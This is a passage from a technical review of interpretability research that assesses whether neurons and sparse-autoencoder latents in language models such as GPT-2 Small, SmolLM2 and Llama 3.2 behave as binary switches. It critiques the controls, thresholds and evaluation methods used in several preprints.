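| 5 | 4.5% | 4% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The model has an exclusivity of 95.7%, almost exactly the observed average. Its two correlations were free to vary, so the good fit does not prove that the real neurons are graded, but it does mean that neither the steep gradient nor the exclusivity is evidence of a switch.

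### Controls that do not repeat the search

Balogh drew 1,000 random sets of eight neurons to check whether any such set would show the pattern. Each had seven neurons with firing rates above 50% and one with a rate between 1% and 10%. None matched the real set's range of 94.3 percentage points, and the largest was 53.5. Only ten exceeded the real set's ratio of 2.8 between the output lengths at zero and seven active neurons. But 220 had higher exclusivity than the real set, which again shows that exclusivity is a weak measure.

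The random sets differ from the real one in a crucial way. Balogh found the real eight by searching 3,072 neurons for those that track nonlinearity most closely, whereas the random trials involve no search. Neurons that all track one quantity must also be related to each other, so a selected set will nearly always have a steeper gradient than an unselected one. The result of "none in 1,000" would be a valid significance test only if Balogh had named the eight neurons in advance. (Neuron 2123's own firing rate of 11.3% is also just outside the range used for the random sets.)

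The relation between the number of active neurons and the layer's output also comes partly from how Balogh selected the neurons. The selection used the length of δ, which is part of the output. Tokens with a long δ tend to have a long output, so the selected neurons were bound to predict the output's length to some extent.

Another control runs the analysis on a GPT-2 Small with random, untrained weights. In that network, neuron 2123 is on for about 78% of tokens, regardless of how many of the seven other neurons are on. The control reuses the neuron numbers from the trained model, which are arbitrary choices in an untrained network. It therefore shows that the pattern depends on training, but not how strong a pattern the full search would have found in the untrained network.

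All of Balogh's 10,000 resamples of the tokens kept the same order, so the pattern is not a sampling accident. However, there is no comparison with another search. For example, an analyst could select one neuron whose activation rises as tokens become more common and seven whose activation falls, and see whether they produce a similar gradient. Repeating the whole search on graded surrogate data would test more directly whether the neurons are switches.

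### Removing the layer and removing the neuron

For the last column of the main table, Balogh replaced the layer's output with zero for the tokens at each level and measured how much worse GPT-2 Small predicted the next token. Perplexity rose by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven neurons was on and by 10.1% on tokens where all seven were.

This is good evidence that the number of active neurons indicates how much the layer matters, but it doesn't show that the neurons control anything, because the intervention removes all 3,072 at once. The output it removes is also 2.8 times as long at one end of the scale as at the other, so a larger effect where the output is longer is unsurprising. A graded measure, such as the length of the output, might sort the tokens just as well.

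Interventions on neuron 2123 alone have almost no effect. Setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level, and forcing it on when all seven others are on has no measurable effect. Balogh accepts that the neuron is diagnostic, not causal, and compares it to a display that counts votes. It may be a reliable display, but it is not a switch under the causal definition of an on/off state.

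Balogh also argues that the layer is useless or slightly harmful when all seven neurons are on, because it lowers the average probability of the correct next token. Yet removing the layer on those tokens raises perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, which makes it especially sensitive to very low probabilities. Suppose the layer changes the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.8 in one place and from 0.001 to 0.01 in another. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.41, but perplexity also falls. GPT-2 was trained to minimise the same logarithmic loss, so by that measure the layer is still useful on these tokens.

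### What the bits predict

The claim that the routing decision is binary is based mainly on a comparison between 79.2% accuracy with bits and 78.8% with continuous activations. Balogh made that comparison with a different set of eight neurons, chosen to separate slightly nonlinear tokens from linear ones. That set includes only one of the seven default-on neurons, number 2600, and does not include neuron 2123.

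Both accuracies are only slightly above the 75% achieved by always giving the more common answer. Compared with that baseline, the bits make about 17% fewer errors and the continuous activations about 15% fewer. When two predictors are this weak, a tie is little evidence of whether one has lost information. A small decision tree built from bits did a little better, with 80.7% against 74.7% for a constant answer, but Balogh reports no equivalent result for continuous activations.

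The target was also binary, because Balogh made it by splitting the length of δ at its top quarter. When the target was continuous (the length of the output), the bits explained 22% of the variance and the activations explained 36%. This loss of about two fifths is close to the loss from splitting a single bell-shaped variable at its median.

Another of Balogh's arguments for discreteness is that smooth functions fail to describe δ. Polynomials up to degree 7 explained at most 6% of its variance in the tenth of the twelve layers and 26% in the last, even on the most nonlinear tokens. Clustering the tokens and fitting each cluster separately did not help. But a full polynomial of degree 7 in the 50 variables Balogh used has about 264 million terms, far too many to estimate from 100,000 tokens. The poor fits rule out simple polynomials but not smooth functions in general, and a GELU layer is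 a smooth function of its input however its neurons behave.

### The other layers

Balogh repeated the search in all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small. The first layer had one default-on neuron. The next three had none, but each had a single "gateway" neuron that was on in most of the patterns typical of slightly nonlinear tokens. The three layers after that had neither kind. The last five had one, three, none, three and seven default-on neurons, which Balogh describes as a structure that develops with depth.

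The evidence for the middle of this sequence is weak. In the second-to-last layer, the exception neuron is on for 20% of tokens and its exclusivity is about 85%. If that layer's default-on neurons have the same average firing rate as those in the last layer, exclusivity would be 81% even if the neurons fired independently. Balogh also lists a consistent gradient for the tenth layer but identifies no default-on neurons there to count.

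A month later, Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, concluded instead that the structure exists only in the last layer. The new measure is the overlap between two neurons, the number of tokens with both on divided by the number with at least one on. One pair in the last layer has an overlap of 0.998, while the highest value in any other layer is 0.38. But the automatic search for such neurons in every layer reached only 0.12 in the last one. Because it missed the structure Balogh already knew was there, its failure to find any in the other layers is weak evidence that they have none.

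### A second cut for neuron 2123

*Darkness Visible* also changes the definition of "on" for neuron 2123. The neuron's activations now appear bimodal, with a large peak near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. Balogh raises the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0, where the density between the peaks is lowest, and says that any threshold from 0.7 to 1.5 gives similar results. The new threshold is closer to an unsupervised choice because it comes from the distribution of the activations, but the neuron itself was still chosen through the earlier search.

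The two preprints do not agree on the neuron's basic statistics, although both use about half a million tokens from the same collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2123 on, cut at 0.1 | 11.3% | 70.9% |
| Neuron 2123 on, cut at 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Tokens with none of the seven on | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Part of the difference may arise because the later work counts a neuron as on when the absolute value of its output exceeds 0.1. A GELU neuron outputs values between −0.1 and −0.17 for inputs between roughly −1.5 and −0.25, and these count as on even though they are at the low end of the neuron's range. But using absolute values can't explain a peak at 0.3, or why nearly twice as many activations exceed 1.0.

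Neuron 2123's relation to the default-on neurons also differs. In the earlier data, neuron 2 was on 0.41 times as often when neuron 2123 was on as it was overall. In *Darkness Visible*, five of the seven are on 0.96 to 1.01 times as often when the exception handler is active as overall, which is essentially no relation. The absolute-value rule might explain this too, but the firing rate of neuron 2123 and its link to the others both remain uncertain until someone reconciles the two sets of numbers.

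The intervention results in *Darkness Visible* are more consistent with the earlier ones. Balogh identifies twenty neurons, including 2123, as the exception handler. Setting all twenty to zero raises perplexity by 2.1%, whereas removing the whole layer in the earlier work raised it by 16.9%. Five of the twenty, including 2123, produce 54% of the length of the output on exception tokens but account for only a 0.2% rise in perplexity. A neuron can therefore stand out in the activations but have little effect on the predictions.

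### Larger models

Balogh reports that the clean pattern does not appear in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, which have 4,096 and 5,120 neurons per layer. One proposed explanation is that a small network must switch sharply because it lacks the capacity for smoother solutions.

That explanation may be unnecessary. Balogh tested the larger models using the neuron numbers found in GPT-2 Small, but these numbers don't correspond across models. In GPT-2 Medium, neuron 2123 is on for about 2% of tokens, and for 58% of tokens none of the seven supposedly default-on neurons is on. We should expect to find no pattern among neurons chosen arbitrarily, so the test doesn't show whether the finding replicates. Balogh leaves a proper search of the larger models to future work.

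*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) provides better evidence on larger models, though not about particular neurons. It covers GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and four Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Balogh replaced one MLP layer at a time with its best linear approximation and measured how much the prediction error rose on each token. If tokens came in two kinds, those that need the nonlinear computation and those that don't, the increases should fall into two groups.

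The increases form a continuum with a long tail. In the thirteenth layer of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45. Balogh divided the layer's inputs into 20 clusters to look for regions where tokens consistently did or did not need the nonlinear computation, and found none in any of the three layers examined. A classifier given the full input could only weakly predict which tokens needed the computation. The probability that it ranked a token that did above one that didn't was between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5.

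These results also weaken the case for describing neuron patterns as grammatical rules. At first, function words and content words seemed to differ in whether they needed nonlinear computation. Balogh then listed 221 tokens that needed it in one set of Wikipedia articles and checked them in others. Of the 149 that appeared often enough, only 32% still needed it, and for 27% the linear map now did better than the original layer. The correlation between the two sets was 0.04. Balogh calls the function-word account wrong and recommends testing such labels on new texts. The rule that neuron 2821 applies a "correction for function words" comes from a different model and a different measure of nonlinearity, but Balogh also inferred it from a single collection of texts, so it should be tested on new texts too.

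All the models in these three preprints use ordinary MLP layers. Many newer language models use gated ones, where each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input:

activation = σ(g) · u

Here σ is a nonlinear function similar to GELU, and g and u come from separate linear maps. If σ(g) is 2 and u is 0.02, the activation is 0.04, so a threshold of 0.1 would count the neuron as off even though its gate is open. If u is −3, the activation is −6, which the same threshold would also count as off. An analyst could threshold the gate instead, but the resulting bit wouldn't show whether anything passed through the gate. Balogh warns that gated layers may switch differently and makes no claim about them.

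### A test without the output

Even where the evidence in GPT-2 Small is strong, it does not test unsupervised discovery. Balogh set the first cut by hand, split the tokens into two groups by how the layer's output behaved, and selected neurons that differed between the groups. Balogh used the measure of nonlinearity as a label throughout.

In an unsupervised test, a joint method would receive only the activations of all 3,072 neurons. If the routing account is right, the method should place neuron 2123 and the seven others in one group and choose similar cuts for them on different sets of texts. The analyst could then check whether the exact activation of neuron 2123 still helps to predict the other seven once its bit is known. It should not help if a switch links these neurons, but it does help in the graded model, because a value just above the cut goes with a less unusual context than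 a value far above it.

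## Learned features that are forced to be binary

Balogh thresholded individual neurons, whereas sparse autoencoders first learn directions and then threshold the readout along each one. They normally keep the size of any readout that passes, but two research groups have discarded it, so that a latent can only be 0 or 1, and measured what is lost.

### Three ways to cut a latent

The encoder first computes one number for each latent, here called its input, by applying a linear map and adding a constant. With a ReLU, every latent with a positive input is on. A top-k SAE keeps only the k largest inputs on each token, so the threshold varies from token to token. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, passes inputs above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. The table applies these rules to four latents on one token.

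| Rule | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| ReLU with all inputs lowered by 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Top-k with k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Binary with thresholds of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose latent B's input of 0.3 is only interference. A ReLU SAE can remove it by lowering the inputs, but that also makes C and D look weaker than they are. JumpReLU removes it without changing C and D.

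The first SAEs' penalty on total strength causes a similar underestimate. If one latent reconstructs a feature of strength 1 and the penalty weight is 1, the loss for a strength f is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5, half the true value. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the encoder having to both detect which features are present and estimate how strong they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty, so their gated SAE calculates the two separately and penalises only the first. When both calculations use the same directions, a gated SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

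In models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. This is good evidence for detecting whether a feature is present separately from estimating its strength, but not for discarding the strength, because gated SAEs still use it in the reconstruction.

### What a learned threshold responds to

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) trains JumpReLU thresholds by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active latents. Suppose a latent measures its feature's strength exactly and no other latent overlaps with it. Leaving out a feature of strength z adds z² to this sum, while including it adds λ. The best threshold is therefore √λ, so with λ = 0.25 the latent switches on at 0.5.

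This result doesn't depend on how the strengths are distributed. A feature whose strengths follow a single smooth curve gets the same threshold as one whose strengths form two well-separated groups, because the threshold is the strength at which the benefit of using a feature outweighs the penalty for using it. Raising λ moves the threshold even though the network hasn't changed.

Interference from other features makes the threshold more informative. If most inputs near the threshold come from interference, turning the latent on for them adds error, so training raises the threshold above them. The threshold stops moving if it reaches a gap in the distribution, because a small shift there doesn't change which tokens turn the latent on. A JumpReLU threshold can therefore mark a real boundary between noise and signal, but the presence of a threshold isn't evidence that such a boundary exists.

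Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, top-k and gated SAEs, each with 131,000 latents, on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. For a given number of active latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as top-k SAEs and better than gated SAEs. Five people rated latents from all three kinds as about equally interpretable.

### Training through a step

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. This doesn't work through a step function, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Researchers therefore use a *straight-through gradient*, in which they compute the output with the real step but substitute the slope of a smoother function when they compute the adjustments.

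For JumpReLU thresholds, this substitution has a precise justification. Moving a threshold slightly does not affect the loss on most single tokens, but it does affect the average loss, because a few tokens have inputs that the threshold crosses. The average changes at a rate of

(average saving in error from keeping the latent on at the threshold − λ) × density of inputs at the threshold

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this from the tokens whose inputs fall in a narrow window around the threshold. With normalised activations, a window 0.001 wide worked well. A much narrower window would contain too few tokens, and a much wider one would include tokens whose inputs are far from the threshold.

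Binary latents depend on the substitute gradient more than JumpReLU latents do. A JumpReLU latent outputs its strength when it is on, so ordinary gradients can train its direction. A binary latent outputs 1 whenever it is on, however large its input is, so the encoder learns about reconstruction only through the substitute. Both groups that trained binary latents used the slope of a sigmoid as the substitute. That slope is 0.25 at the threshold and still 0.10 at a distance of 2, so tokens far from the threshold influence training as if they were near it. This can work in practice, but a poor result might come from the training method rather than the activations.

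### Binary coders for SmolLM2

Earlier work had made learned features discrete. As Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) recount in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Tamkin and colleagues introduced codebook features in 2023 by adding sparse binary bottlenecks to a network and training it further. In 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues rounded the strengths in trained SAEs to 8 bits to store them efficiently. Only the choice of codes passes through a codebook bottleneck, so the causal claim is true by construction for the altered network, though not necessarily for the original. Rounding leaves the network unchanged but keeps 256 levels instead of two.

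Quirke and colleagues wanted to describe an existing network with bits. They worried that the exact strengths of ordinary SAE latents carry uninterpretable information. In SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, activations in the top 70% of one continuous latent's range occurred inside Python documentation, while lower activations occurred on many kinds of text. A latent that can only be 0 or 1 has no varying strength to carry extra information.

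Their binary SAE computes

W_dec · Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

where Binarise replaces each positive number by 1 and everything else by 0. The output is thus a constant plus the sum of at most k fixed vectors. Most of the experiments use *skip-transcoders*, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input and include a direct linear map between the two. The latents then have to account only for what the linear map misses.

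To score a latent, Quirke and colleagues gave another language model, Llama 3.1, 40 text passages that activated the latent and asked it to explain the latent. Llama 3.1 then tried to use the explanation to sort 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. In the "detection" version it judged whole passages, and in the "fuzzing" version it judged whether a highlighted token activated the latent. The result is an F1-score, which combines precision and recall. Always answering "yes" would give 0.67.

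In SmolLM2-135M, binary skip-transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and at every number of active latents tested. But they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately, and replacing that output with theirs harmed next-token prediction more. When latents were weighted by firing rate, binary ones often scored lower than continuous ones.

A few very frequent latents caused this. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent fired on over half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.4. The plain average is 0.90, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.48, because the frequent latent has 83% of the weight.

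That sensitivity also makes the weighted scores uncertain. Quirke and colleagues sampled 100 latents per layer, so a weighted score can depend on whether the sample includes one very frequent latent.

The larger SmolLM2-1.7B gave a different result. Each score is an average over four layers with 32 active latents:

| Score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
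| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here binary latents do better than continuous ones on all four measures. Three of the continuous scores are close to what always answering "yes" would give, so the continuous transcoder may just have been weak. The comparison also uses a single training run, and runs can differ a great deal. *Position* (2025) reports a matching score of about 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match, between the latents of two JumpReLU SAEs that differed only in the training run.

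### Predicting concepts from a few latents

Quirke and colleagues also used sparse probing, which relates to the informational claim about a bit. In this test, a simple classifier has to recognise labelled concepts from a few latents. The table gives average scores for SmolLM2-135M over three runs.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
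| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Fine-tuning here means training the coder a little more so that the language model's predictions stay close to the original ones. The paper's text describes binary coders as worse before fine-tuning and better after it. But in its results they are better in three of the four layers and worse in layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning.

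A third variant did even better before fine-tuning. It divides the latents into k groups and turns on the strongest latent in each. This grouping made it possible to train with Gumbel-Softmax, a different gradient estimate that was unstable with ordinary top-k selection. The variant scored 69.5 in layer 0, compared with 64.5 for the plain binary coder. Some of the drop in performance from binarisation is therefore due to the training method.

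These scores show that knowing which latents are on can be enough to recognise a concept, at least when the concept is labelled as present or absent. They are weaker evidence that the latents are the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with a random encoder or decoder that was frozen during training scored within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five latents. The gaps between binary and continuous coders are about the same size.

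### Whether polysemanticity has to come back

Quirke and colleagues conclude that they removed one source of polysemanticity, the low activations, but that polysemanticity reappeared in very frequent latents. They suspect that no method can eliminate it, though they say they cannot prove this. If they are right, it would be a mistake to hope to break activations down completely into interpretable features. They do not recommend binary coders for most purposes.

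The same results could also be explained in several more ordinary ways. The first is that, with 32 active latents each, a binary coder conveys less information than a coder that also records each latent's strength. Choosing 32 latents out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits, and recording their strengths to 8 bits each takes another 256. A binary coder would need about 59 active latents to convey as much.

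Width matters for a related reason. Suppose a feature's strength varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. One binary latent with a fixed strength of 1 leaves an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. Two latents, one for each half of the range, reduce it to 0.021. A binary coder can therefore represent graded features by using more latents for each. If it has too few, the frequent latents might carry the leftover detail, even if every underlying feature has a single clear meaning. Quirke and colleagues warn that the best width for a binary coder could be impractically large.

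Top-k selection may also create the frequent latents. A continuous coder can give a selected latent a strength close to zero, whereas a binary one adds the latent's whole vector. If a token needs only 20 latents but more than 32 have positive inputs, the binary coder still turns on 32, including 12 it doesn't need. Training could easily solve this by making a few latents fire on most tokens while the constant b_dec cancels their effect. Those latents would look uninterpretable because they represent nothing. Letting the number of active latents vary between tokens would test this explanation.

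One of their own experiments doesn't necessarily rule it out. They sorted binary latents into groups by fuzzing score, with about equal firing counts, and set one group at a time to zero. This raised the loss by a similar amount for nearly every group, apart from two with very high scores. But zeroing a latent that is almost always on also removes a constant that the rest of the coder relies on. Replacing each latent with its average would separate the effect of losing that constant from the effect of losing the latent's on/off signal.

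Binary SAEs trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, collapsed to using almost none of their latents, so Quirke and colleagues trained them with a different optimiser. They also used that optimiser for both coders in the 1.7B model, but used Adam for most coders in the 135M model. Model size, optimiser and chance could therefore all contribute to the different results. Some coders also had many latents that never fired, and all the training text came from SmolLM2's own data.

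The interpretability scores are also uncertain because a binary latent can get a perfect score even if it often misses its concept. One latent with a perfect score had an explanation about the verb "search", yet it stayed off for several uses of that word in the same passages. The test could not detect these misses because its random passages seldom contained the word. With top-k selection, a latent can miss a token just because enough other latents had larger inputs.

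### An autoencoder that minimises entropy

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that turns each latent on if its input is at least zero, with no limit on how many may be on. The encoder has no constant term, so the threshold is fixed at zero. A latent can therefore be on rarely only if its direction points away from the average activation vector. If its inputs follow a bell curve, their mean has to be 2.3 standard deviations below zero for the latent to be on 1% of the time.

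The training loss adds two penalties to the reconstruction error. The first penalizes the entropy of the latents, calculated from each latent's firing rate over a batch of 512 activation vectors. The second penalizes the covariance between every pair of latents, which discourages duplicates. Both are easy to compute because the latents are binary. With continuous activations, estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions would be impractical.

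To check the entropy estimates, Cho and colleagues generated artificial vectors of 2,048 numbers. For each vector, they flipped a fair coin for each of r fixed, mutually perpendicular directions to decide whether to include it, then summed the included directions. The true entropy is therefore r bits. For values of r up to 512, the trained autoencoder's estimates closely matched r, but without the penalties they were too high.

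This test assumes that features are binary, which is the point in question. Its factors are exactly on or off, perpendicular, fewer than the dimensions and active half the time, so there is no superposition and neither state is rare. Success shows that the method can find binary factors under favourable conditions, but not what it does with graded ones. Encoding a factor that varies evenly from 0 to 1 takes 1 bit for two levels, 2 for four and 3 for eight, so the number of bits depends on how much accuracy the loss requires. Cho and colleagues also estimate that activation vectors in Llama 3.2-1B, a small Meta model, contain fewer than 700 bits. If the model's features are graded, that estimate also depends on the accuracy required.

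The learned features can also match the total entropy without matching the underlying factors. The covariance penalty measures only pairwise relations, so it would miss the dependence among three signs whose product is always positive, and the autoencoder's total would be 3 bits instead of 2.

### How many latents are interpretable

Cho and colleagues then trained autoencoders on activations from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, with four latents per dimension. They asked GPT-4.1 what the tokens that activated a latent had in common, then showed it up to eight more such tokens and asked whether the description fitted each one. A latent's score is the share of "yes" answers. The table gives the number of latents with a score above zero and, in brackets, the average score of all active latents.

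| Layer | Top-k SAE | SAE with a fixed cut at 0.5 | Binary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,763 (0.445) | 6 (0.294) | 2,449 (0.439) |
| 1B, layer 9 | 2,542 (0.461) | 80 (0.596) | 3,624 (0.394) |
| 1B, layer 11 | 2,684 (0.452) | 1,026 (0.557) | 4,140 (0.382) |
| 1B, layer 14 | 2,004 (0.418) | 2,250 (0.435) | 3,971 (0.323) |
| 3B, layer 20 | 2,508 (0.425) | 3,580 (0.437) | 6,805 (0.348) |

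The binary autoencoder has the most interpretable latents in four of the five cases. In layer 5, the top-k SAE has more, contrary to the paper's claim that the binary autoencoder always finds the largest number. The fixed-cut SAE is a weak baseline in the early layers. Cho and colleagues call it gated, but its threshold stays at 0.5 for every latent, and almost no activations exceed it in layer 5.

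A latent counts as interpretable if it gets at least one "yes" from GPT-4.1. With eight questions per latent, 57% of meaningless latents would pass if GPT-4.1 wrongly output "yes" 10% of the time. Adding up the scores of all active latents is a stricter measure. In layer 11, the total is about 2,090 for the binary autoencoder and 1,540 for the top-k SAE, so the binary autoencoder's lead does not depend entirely on the one-"yes" rule.

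Cho and colleagues attribute the binary autoencoder's lower average scores to features that are hard to describe, such as word fragments, and note that its best 3,500 latents in layer 11 average 0.574. A fair comparison also excludes the other methods' uninterpretable latents. The top-k SAE's 2,684 interpretable latents average 0.575, so the binary autoencoder's advantage is about 800 more latents of the same average quality.

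More latents do not necessarily mean more features. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous property such as colour has to occupy several binary latents, and they suggest that this is why the number of active binary latents roughly doubles between layers 5 and 14 while most SAE counts change less. If so, part of the advantage comes from splitting continuous features across several latents.

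### Adding bits back

Cho and colleagues also tried giving each feature more than one bit. With two bits, the decoder receives 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and with C bits it receives one of 2^C levels. The number of directions in the decoder stays the same. These are the results for layer 11, with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Bits per feature | Reconstruction error | Interpretable features | Average score |
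|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

The second bit cuts the error by 30%, and the next two bring the total reduction to 40%. If every feature had a single "on" strength and the decoder had found it, extra levels would not reduce the error. The reduction is therefore some evidence that strength matters, but it is not conclusive, because each extra bit also has its own direction in the encoder. The bits in a group can respond to different properties, which gives the autoencoder more freedom than finer levels of one property would.

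A cleaner test would apply two-level replacement to the latents of an ordinary SAE, which avoids any difference in training.

### Opposite reports on very frequent latents

Quirke and colleagues found that binarisation creates very frequent latents, while Cho and colleagues report that their binary autoencoder eliminates them. The two teams used different objectives. Top-k selection limits how many latents are on for each token but not how often any one latent is on, so the same 32 latents could fire on every token. Cho and colleagues' penalties apply across a batch, so firing rates affect them directly.

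An entropy penalty does not simply favour rare latents. The paper's formula for the penalty on a latent is −p log₂ p, which omits the −(1 − p) log₂(1 − p) term in the full entropy of a bit.

| Firing rate | −p log₂ p | Full entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Both versions discourage firing rates in the middle and charge nothing for a latent that is always on. They can even discourage splitting a frequent latent into rare ones. By the full formula, one latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 1 bit, while ten that fire on 5% each cost 2.9. A latent that is always on also has no covariance with any other. (The artificial test suggests that the actual calculation used the full entropy, since r latents with a firing rate of 50% would give only r/2 bits by the shorter formula.)

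The way Cho and colleagues measure activity could also conceal frequent latents. Binary latents have no strength by which to rank them, so the paper defines *burstiness* as

log₂ |b − p|

where b is the latent's bit and p its average. For a latent with a firing rate of 1%, this is about 0 when the latent is on and −6.6 when it is off. With a firing rate of 99%, it is −6.6 when the latent is on and about 0 when it is off. A latent that is nearly always on thus appears to be active on the few tokens where it is off. This is reasonable if the aim is to find informative events, but any count of dense latents based on burstiness will come out low. Only the firing rates of the raw bits are comparable with those in Quirke and colleagues' work.

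The continuous baselines differ as well. Quirke and colleagues compared binary coders with an unusually sparse continuous transcoder, whose latents all had firing rates below 10%, while Cho and colleagues' baselines included ReLU SAEs with dense latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recorded the highest firing rate of any latent in each of many SAEs, and the median was at least 99% for ReLU, gated and JumpReLU SAEs and 60% for top-k SAEs. Latents that are almost always on are therefore common even without binarisation, though an SAE usually has very few of them.

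*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) describes codes made of groups of bits, with exactly one bit on in each group, trained with an adjustable penalty on uneven bit use. A stronger penalty spread activity more evenly but made reconstruction worse. Settling the disagreement would require training both kinds of binary coder on the same layer with the same number of latents and counting the raw bits.

### Frequent latents as real signals

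Both teams treat very frequent latents as a fault. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of these latents reflect something in the network. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified its dense latents, those that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed from the activations the directions that these latents span. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect.

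The experiment is good evidence that dense latents come from a particular part of the activations and not just from the training procedure, but it doesn't show that each dense latent is a feature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some may be noisy mixtures of rare features, or may cover the right directions without lining up with them.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative. Each latent in such a pair has an off state at exactly zero and looks like a switch, even though the pair represents a single continuous quantity.

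Sun and colleagues identified some signals that are clearly graded. One class of latents tracks how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. The team found these latents using the raw readout, without the thresholds, because they hypothesized that the direction encodes position whether or not the latent is on. Other classes track properties that are closer to yes-or-no, such as whether a token is a content word or whether the next token should start with a given letter. The team could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

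These results suggest another explanation for the frequent binary latents. Approximating a dense, graded signal with bits takes several thresholds along the same line, and a latent with a threshold near the middle would be on for about half of all tokens. Each latent would look meaningless on its own, even though the signal is orderly. In Quirke and colleagues' skip-transcoders, the linear map should account for any part of the output that depends linearly on such a signal, so the explanation would apply there only to a part that depends on it nonlinearly. One could test the explanation by checking whether several frequent binary latents share a direction.

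### Random networks as a check

Networks that have learned nothing also have interpretable latents, which makes these latents weaker evidence of learned states. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 latents per SAE with the same kind of fuzzing test that Quirke and colleagues used.

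The scores for trained and random networks were often close in the larger models, but the trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest ones. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance. The scores therefore depend on the network treating the same token consistently, which a random network also does.

Heap and colleagues found that latents in random and trained networks differed in how widely their activity spread over different tokens. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract.

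This matters especially for binary latents, because text is discrete. A token either is "search" or it isn't, so a latent that responds to one token has a genuine on/off state even in a network with random weights. Such latents would also score well on fuzzing. An advantage for binary coders could therefore mean only that they learn more single-token latents. One could test this by training binary and continuous coders on both trained and random networks, and comparing them only on latents that respond to many different tokens.

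## Features with degrees or many values

Cho and colleagues suggested that a continuous property such as colour has to occupy several binary latents. Two states don't describe such a property correctly. Thresholding loses different information depending on whether a property varies by degrees, lies along a curve or takes several separate values.

### Strengths that change the outcome

The ordinary SAE latents that Quirke and colleagues examined suggest that strong and weak activations of the same latent can mean different things.

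Steering is a more direct test of whether strength matters. An analyst adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation vector and observes how the output changes. The fixed vector is usually the average activation on prompts that express a concept minus the average on prompts that don't. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed a simplified model in which each token's score, called a logit, changes in proportion to α and the logits are then converted into probabilities. They proved that most tokens become more likely as α increases to some value and less likely beyond it. Only the tokens most strongly tied to the concept keep becoming more likely. Their experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

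Suppose three tokens have the logits 4, 2 + α and 2α:

| Steering strength α | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
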